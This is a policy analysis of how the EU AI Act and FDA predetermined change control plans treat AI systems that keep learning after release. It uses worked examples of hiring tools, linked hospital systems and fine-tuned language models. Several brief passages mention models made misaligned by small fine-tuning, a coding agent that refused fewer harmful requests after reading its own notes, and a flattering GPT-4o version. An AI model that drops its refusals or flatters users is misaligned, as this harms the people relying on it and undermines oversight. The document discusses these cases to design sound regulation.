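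A retraining round may take the tool outside those limits even if the vendor follows its process exactly. That result was not part of the plan, so it is a substantial modification if it affects compliance. The vendor will discover this only when it measures the tool, and recruiters may have used the new version for weeks by then. The vendor can avoid this problem by testing every update before it goes into service. An assistant that learns by writing notes has no such checkpoint unless its developer adds one, for instance by holding back new notes until the assistant has been tested with them.

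For a new assessment, the EU's *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on product rules, lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. This works well for a machine that gets a new motor but keeps its frame. It is less helpful for a network in which every task uses the same weights, because the provider would first have to show which aspects had stayed the same.

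Correcting a system can also count as a modification. CERRE's list of changes that could alter a system's risks includes making a model unlearn something, reconfiguring its filters and changing the arrangements for human oversight. A vendor that expects to delete harmful things a system has learned should therefore explain in its plan how it will do so. Restoring the exact version it originally assessed should be much easier to defend.

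### Choosing between a narrow and a broad plan

The exception gives providers what CERRE describes as a strategic choice. Under a narrow plan, the vendor of the hiring tool might allow one retraining a month, on the same kind of data, and promise that accuracy will never fall more than two percentage points below its level at release. Such a plan is relatively easy to assess, and customers know roughly what they will get. But an unforeseen improvement may need a new assessment, and a tight accuracy limit can produce false alarms.

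Suppose the tool is 80% accurate and the vendor checks it each month on 1,000 fresh applications. The standard error of the result is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or about 1.3 percentage points. A tool that hasn't changed at all will score below 78% in about 6% of checks, just by chance. Over twelve months, the vendor has a 51% chance of at least one apparent breach. With 10,000 applications per check, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and such false alarms practically disappear. A narrow plan therefore works only if the provider can afford large tests, which is easier for a vendor with many customers.

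Under a broad plan, the vendor might let the tool adapt to new roles and to each retailer's recruiters, as long as accuracy stays above 70%. The tool would seldom need a new assessment, but the vendor should have to show at the outset that the tool would meet the requirements after any change the plan allows, which is far harder than testing one version. The sandboxes that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could supply some of the evidence, though they can miss outcomes.

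A system with a broad plan must still follow the rules. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and authorities could decide that 71% is not appropriate for decisions about people's jobs. But the plan removes the automatic trigger for a reassessment. Since the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own plan, an outsider might not examine it until something has gone wrong.

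The choice between a broad and a narrow plan also affects customers. If a retailer makes a substantial modification to the tool, the Act treats the retailer as the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. A broad plan protects customers from this by covering more of what they are likely to do, but it gives them less information about how the tool will behave. A buyer with good lawyers may ask for a narrow plan for the tool's learning and a broad one for its settings.

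### A hiring tool retrained on recent applications

In CERRE's first case, a retailer uses a hiring tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, adding performance reviews, attendance records and a feature that assesses candidates from video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if it was not anticipated in the initial assessment, because the purpose and the risks have changed. It is less clear whether four variants of this case would be substantial modifications.

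| Change to the tool | Who makes it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks applicants for all jobs, not just entry-level ones | Retailer | Whether wider use within one listed purpose alters that purpose |
| It learns from the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the plan covered retraining and its effects on different groups |
| It uses new scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, through the vendor's own settings page | Whether the assessment covered the full range of settings |
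| It runs on a newer general-purpose model | Vendor | Whether the plan covered a change of model that significantly affects accuracy |

The second variant is the closest to continual learning. CERRE describes it as routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind, which may have the side effect of slightly shifting the tool's performance between demographic groups. Each shift may be too small to matter by itself, but the shifts can add up. If the tool shortlists women at 0.97 times the rate of men at release, and each quarterly retraining lowers that ratio by 0.02, the ratio will be 0.81 after two years.

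If the plan limits each update to a change of 0.03 from the previous version, the tool never breaches it. If the limit is 0.05 from the release version, the third retraining breaches it, at 0.91. The Act seems to favour the second approach, since Article 3(23) refers back to the initial assessment. But if the vendor assessed a plan that used the first approach, every update would arguably count as foreseen. As a backstop, CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. It adds that regulators should weigh this against the extra work for companies. For a learning system the check looks worth the effort, because the vendor already has to measure the tool for Article 72 and needs only to compare the results with the original ones.

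In this variant, the retailer's own staff retrain the tool. If a court later decided that the shift was a substantial modification, the retailer would have become a provider without realizing it. The original vendor would have to cooperate by supplying information and technical access. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so after the sale the vendor could be monitoring a version that the retailer no longer uses.

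The vendor might also want to compare two versions of the tool on real applicants, as Cursor does with programmers. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It allows such tests of high-risk systems under conditions that include a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. CERRE warns that a comparison inside a product already on sale might count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. A company that released a version every few hours, as Cursor does, could hardly get separate approval for each test, so it would have to include the comparisons in its original plan.

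### Four linked hospital systems

In CERRE's second case, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of an operation. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious if A rates the patient as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards. It raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, so that nurses get fewer false alarms. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home. Each vendor has assessed its own system, and each system performs acceptably in isolation.

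The provider of A then releases a planned update that recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients. A is now more accurate for elderly people. Because the plan covered this update, it is probably not a substantial modification.

This improvement could still do harm, as in the following example with invented figures. Suppose A used to overestimate the risk for 200 older patients and now correctly moves them into the low-risk class, which already contains 1,000 patients. On the ward, 20 of the 1,000 and 12 of the 200 will deteriorate. C detects 90% of these cases with its strict settings and 70% with its loose ones.

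Before the update, C misses 6 of the 20 and about 1 of the 12, or roughly 7 patients in total. Afterwards it uses the loose settings for all 32 and misses 30% of them, or almost 10. The number of missed patients rises by a third, even though A has become more accurate and nobody has changed C. The vendor had tuned C's loose settings for a group with fewer frail patients. B might also give the older patients larger doses, if A's high ratings had been keeping their doses down.

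For C, this is data drift. A's provider has a valid plan and C's provider has changed nothing, so the rule on substantial modification may not apply to either provider. The rule is designed for changes to one system, but the fault here lies in how the systems interact.

Other articles might help. Article 26 arguably requires the hospital to check that A's new ratings are still suitable inputs for C, because the hospital controls what A passes to C. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but A's provider may not know that C exists. Article 25 requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, but it is doubtful whether A counts as a component of C when the hospital connected them itself.

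CERRE asks for guidance on who is responsible in such cases. For now, only the hospital can see the whole chain. It could run the old and new versions of A on past patients and compare how many alarms C would have raised with each. A's provider would have to announce the update in advance and keep the old version available. If A learned continually, the hospital would have to repeat the comparison as often as A's ratings shifted. It might do better to have C use a saved version of A and replace that version only after testing the full chain.

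### Application dates, guidelines and standards

None of the high-risk rules apply yet, because the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is difficult to apply to an older system that keeps learning, because the system never had an initial conformity assessment and its provider therefore had no official occasion to foresee what it would learn.

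The Commission has to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page sets no date for them. It does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission list of planned guidance, includes substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring after the sale. The guidelines on substantial modification do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. In May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

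CERRE wants the guidelines to include criteria and worked examples of changes that do and don't count. It suggests borrowing the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The method is to check whether a software update creates or increases a risk that the original assessment did not anticipate. The Commission has since issued guidance on that law (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Because security is a narrower subject than fairness or human oversight, CERRE recommends copying the reasoning but not the thresholds.

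Technical standards are also late. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A 2025 draft of the quality management standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, has a section on changes to AI systems and repeats the Act's definition of a substantial modification almost word for word.

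DIN, the German standards body, published the draft standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October. It is the third part of the series that includes the logging draft, and reading it costs at least €105.20. The logging standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, only six months before the rules for hiring tools take effect. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Providers and the public both have a strong interest in that openness, because much of what Article 14 means in practice will depend on these standards.

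### Whether Article 14 is specific enough to test

Supporters of Article 14 can point out that it has to cover a hiring tool as well as an anaesthesia adviser. A mandatory two-minute human review of each output would be too short for some job applications and dangerously long in an operating theatre. Proportionality lets authorities demand more where the risk or the system's autonomy is greater, and they could expect more of a provider because its system keeps learning. This approach also fits EU product law, in which legislation generally sets the result and standards describe technical means of achieving it.

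Manheim and Homewood argue that Article 14 is too vague to test. Some of the five abilities are easier to test than others. An inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system halts safely, or reverse a decision and check that it stays reversed. It is much harder to establish that a recruiter "properly" understands the hiring tool, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets a provider dispute every item, including the stop button.

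Understanding can be tested in principle. An inspector could give the recruiter 50 recent rankings, ten of which are known to be wrong, and ask which ten the recruiter would check. Someone who chose at random would find two on average, so finding seven would be good evidence of understanding. But Article 14 doesn't specify such a test, a pass mark, or how long a good result remains valid. The recruiter's result might hold for years if the tool is frozen and the applicants stay similar, but it could be out of date by the next update if the tool retrains every month.

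The draft standard may address some of these criticisms. Its table of contents, which DIN has made public, divides oversight measures into reviews after the event, interventions in response to an alert, and continuous monitoring. It lists sections on how quickly people need to react, what to do when they cannot intervene in real time, and overloaded overseers. Another section covers testing for automation bias, which would go further than Article 14's requirement that people remain aware of it. The draft also sets separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state.

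None of the headings refers to systems that learn after release, or to undoing what a system has learned. The section on reviewing oversight assignments would be a natural place to require new evidence that overseers understand the system after a significant change. An inspector could then ask the hiring tool's vendor for the date of its last significant update and the recruiters' results since. If the final standard requires only one demonstration before the sale, a provider could satisfy it with recruiters who understood a version that is no longer in use.

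## Rules for general-purpose models and medical devices

A hiring tool has a stated purpose, so its vendor can plan how it may change. The language model that powers it may also draft contracts and write code, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. The EU AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. In the United States, medical regulators have dealt with changing software for longer, and they can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device.

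### The one-third test

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

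Who has these duties after a released model is changed depends on who changed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model that its provider retrained every night would legally remain one model. The provider would have to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously. These continuing duties suit a learning system better than the rules for high-risk systems, where a new assessment depends on someone recognising a substantial modification.

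Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider then has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too.

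For many language models, one can estimate the training computation as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.4 × 10²³. If later training adjusts all the weights, P is the same in both cases, and the threshold is simply a third of the tokens, or 5 trillion.

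Suppose the insurer downloads this model and retrains it every night on the day's claims. Its 500 employees each handle 50 claims a day, and each claim is 2,000 tokens, so the model trains on 50 million tokens a night. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Training | Tokens | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code, at 500 tokens each | 3 million | 0.00006% |
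| The insurer's claims, one night | 50 million | 0.001% |
| The insurer's claims, one year | 18 billion | 0.4% |
| A coding model that learns from 2 billion tokens every five hours, one year | 3.5 trillion | 70% |

The insurer would need 274 years to reach the threshold. A company on a schedule like Cursor's would pass it after about 17 months, but only if its updates are counted together. The Commission gives no rule for a series of small modifications. It expects original providers to track the total computation over a model's lifecycle, which is a good argument for counting other companies' updates together too.

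The larger problem is that computation, even when added up, is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Researchers have used about as much training as in the table's first row to make models misaligned. An assistant that learns only by writing notes does not change its weights, so it would never get closer to the threshold.

The Commission describes training computation as an imperfect proxy and chose it partly because companies can estimate it easily. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore decide that a small update that removed a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about the update. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifying a model makes a company a provider only in exceptional circumstances, so few companies have a reason to check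 whether their modification does.

One justification for the threshold is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is optimistic because small amounts of training have often surprised researchers.

It can also be unclear who is modifying a model that learns from its users. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor. If a chatbot company keeps each user's version on its own servers, the company is probably still the provider, and its duty to assess risks would cover millions of different copies of what is legally one model. If users run the model on their own computers, each user is a modifier and will almost certainly stay below the threshold.

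### Liability for what a system learns

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that learning in use would undermine any rule that treats a model as a finished product. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training computation to identify powerful models, but this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities in use. Audits before release have the same weakness. An audit might show how well a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but a pharmaceutical company's later use of the model could slowly and inadvertently increase that ability.

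AI laboratories currently know the most about their models and decide what the models can do, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. If models learn in use, some of that control passes to users, who usually know much less about the models and have fewer ways to test them.

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the consequences for liability with an example from insurance. A developer prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may have been unable to recognise the risk, while the developer understands such risks better. The software company chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with risks of its own.

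He leaves the question open. The software company seems the best candidate if it hosts the agents' copies, because it could test them all with the same applications, varying only details that suggest the applicant's race. A single agent has too few clients to see a pattern. If the tool rejects 10 of 100 applicants from one group and 15 of 100 from another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

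Responsibility is easier to assign when users deliberately teach a model to break the law, since they should bear at least some of it. But some of them will be hard to catch or unable to pay, and the developer may deserve part of the blame for selling a tool that users could alter this way.

The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of the question for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product, for instance by supplying updates, can be liable for defects that arise later. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination alone does not give anyone a claim, so the clients in Wilf-Townsend's example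 would have to rely on other laws.

### Regulating companies, copies or the learning mechanism

Continual learning is one of several ways a system can improve without a better base model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". A system can also spend more computation on each answer, use better tools, or draw on data that the model's developer never had. For example, a model with 4 billion weights matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by using more computation per answer. The paper also cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in the original training computation would have, an effect that the one-third test would mostly miss.

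Critics could reply that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve, and many of the most impressive demonstrations used leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain useful, but point out that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve. They want to add other kinds of rules. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose models such rules would affect.

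One option is to regulate the company, which Goemans and colleagues call entity governance. A law could require AI companies to have safety committees, reporting channels and clear accountability, or even a licence. For a learning system, it could require an internal review before anyone switches learning on. Goemans and colleagues concede that such rules can turn into box-ticking, that licences may protect established companies, and that this approach is hard to apply to models anyone can download. Wilf-Townsend adds that a company's conduct during development matters less if the important changes come after release. That objection is weaker for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the company is still operating the system while it learns.

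Regulators could also examine individual copies, since the changes happen there. Monitoring every copy would be expensive, and Wilf-Townsend warns that it could threaten users' privacy. Regulators could limit both problems by giving standard test questions to a random sample of copies, without reading their memories. Testing a few hundred copies would be enough to reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one.

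The remaining option is to regulate the learning mechanism, by restricting how developers let their models change. A regulator would then examine one mechanism for each product, however many copies there were. Wilf-Townsend asks whether it will be possible to permit some kinds of change and block others. This is difficult when learning changes a network's weights, but a regulator can at least require a developer to test each update before using it. American rules for medical devices already work in a similar way.

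### The US plan for changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is burdensome if it retrains its software several times a year. In 2019, the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

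The plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail. The description of modifications states what changes are planned, how often they will happen, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether they will be the same for every hospital. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set criteria and install the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The current version of the guidance (2025) has the same three parts.

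For software that detects a lung disease in chest scans, the plan could cover retraining on data from new patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the software to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The plan could not cover detecting heart disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

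The 2024 guidance also allows for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit what these updates can change. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

Under the 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This prevents gradual decline like that of the hiring tool, whose treatment of women got slightly worse with every retraining. If an update does not meet the criteria and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the manufacturer must not install the update. The manufacturer should also tell users what has changed. If it departs from its plan, the FDA can go to court or have the device seized.

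Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The update was an ordinary new release, and the device does not learn between updates.

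Testing a device that keeps learning would require far more patients. Suppose the lung software really detects 90% of cases and the manufacturer has to show that it detects more than 85%. For an 80% chance of passing at the usual 5% significance level, the manufacturer needs about 280 patients who have the disease. If every test uses new patients, quarterly updates require about 1,100 a year and nightly updates more than 100,000. The manufacturer could reuse the same patients, but if it kept choosing the updates that did best on them, it would gradually come to overestimate the software's accuracy.

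Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers could not identify what was keeping manufacturers from using them.

Outsiders also learn little about how the plans work in practice. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may include both, since manufacturers can leave confidential details out of the summaries.

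### Comparison with the European rule

The AI Act's exception for planned changes under Article 43(4) rests on the same idea, but the American plan is much more specific.

| | US change control plan | EU exception for planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan before the sale | The FDA | Usually the provider itself; for many medical devices, also an independent body |
| How specific the plan must be | A limited number of changes, each with its own test | Not specified |
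| Which versions to compare | The new version with the original and the previous one | Not specified |
| What happens if an update fails its test | The manufacturer does not install it | Not specified |

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also notes that the European rule lacks detail, and calls the FDA's plan the most developed example outside the EU. European guidelines or standards could adopt much of it, including the comparison with the original version, without any change to the Act. Review by an outside body would be harder to copy, because the Act itself allows self-assessment in most cases.

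The American system has weaknesses too. Most of the details in the table come from FDA guidance, which is nonbinding. The system also applies only to medical devices, whereas the European rule covers uses ranging from border control to school admissions.

### Systems with no fixed purpose

A change control plan depends on the device's intended use, because that use determines which patients to test it on and what counts as good performance. A general-purpose assistant has no single intended use on which a regulator could base such a test.

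In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that these devices may change because their manufacturer retrains them, because the model keeps evolving, or because another company updates the general-purpose model on which they run. A manufacturer can hardly list changes that another company has not yet decided to make. One idea in the discussion paper is to monitor the underlying model for drift as well as the device, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. The FDA may need new legal powers for some of its ideas about monitoring devices after they are sold, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026).

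Some people would prefer to regulate generative AI in medicine more like a doctor than a device, according to the Congressional Research Service. Doctors keep learning throughout their careers without having to tell licensing boards in advance what they will learn. But doctors who pick up a bad habit endanger only their own patients, while a shared update can quickly give the same habit to every copy of an AI system. Examiners also know from long experience what doctors who pass an exam can usually do, but they have no comparable experience with AI.

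A plan for a general-purpose system could instead list what must not change. A developer might promise that its assistant will always refuse at least 99% of a set of harmful requests, and that no update will go into service until the assistant passes this test with its current memories loaded. Such a plan would have stopped Shao and colleagues' coding agent, which refused far fewer harmful requests after reading its own notes. It would not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Regulators could add a test after each new kind of failure, but the plan would not have protected the first users to encounter it.
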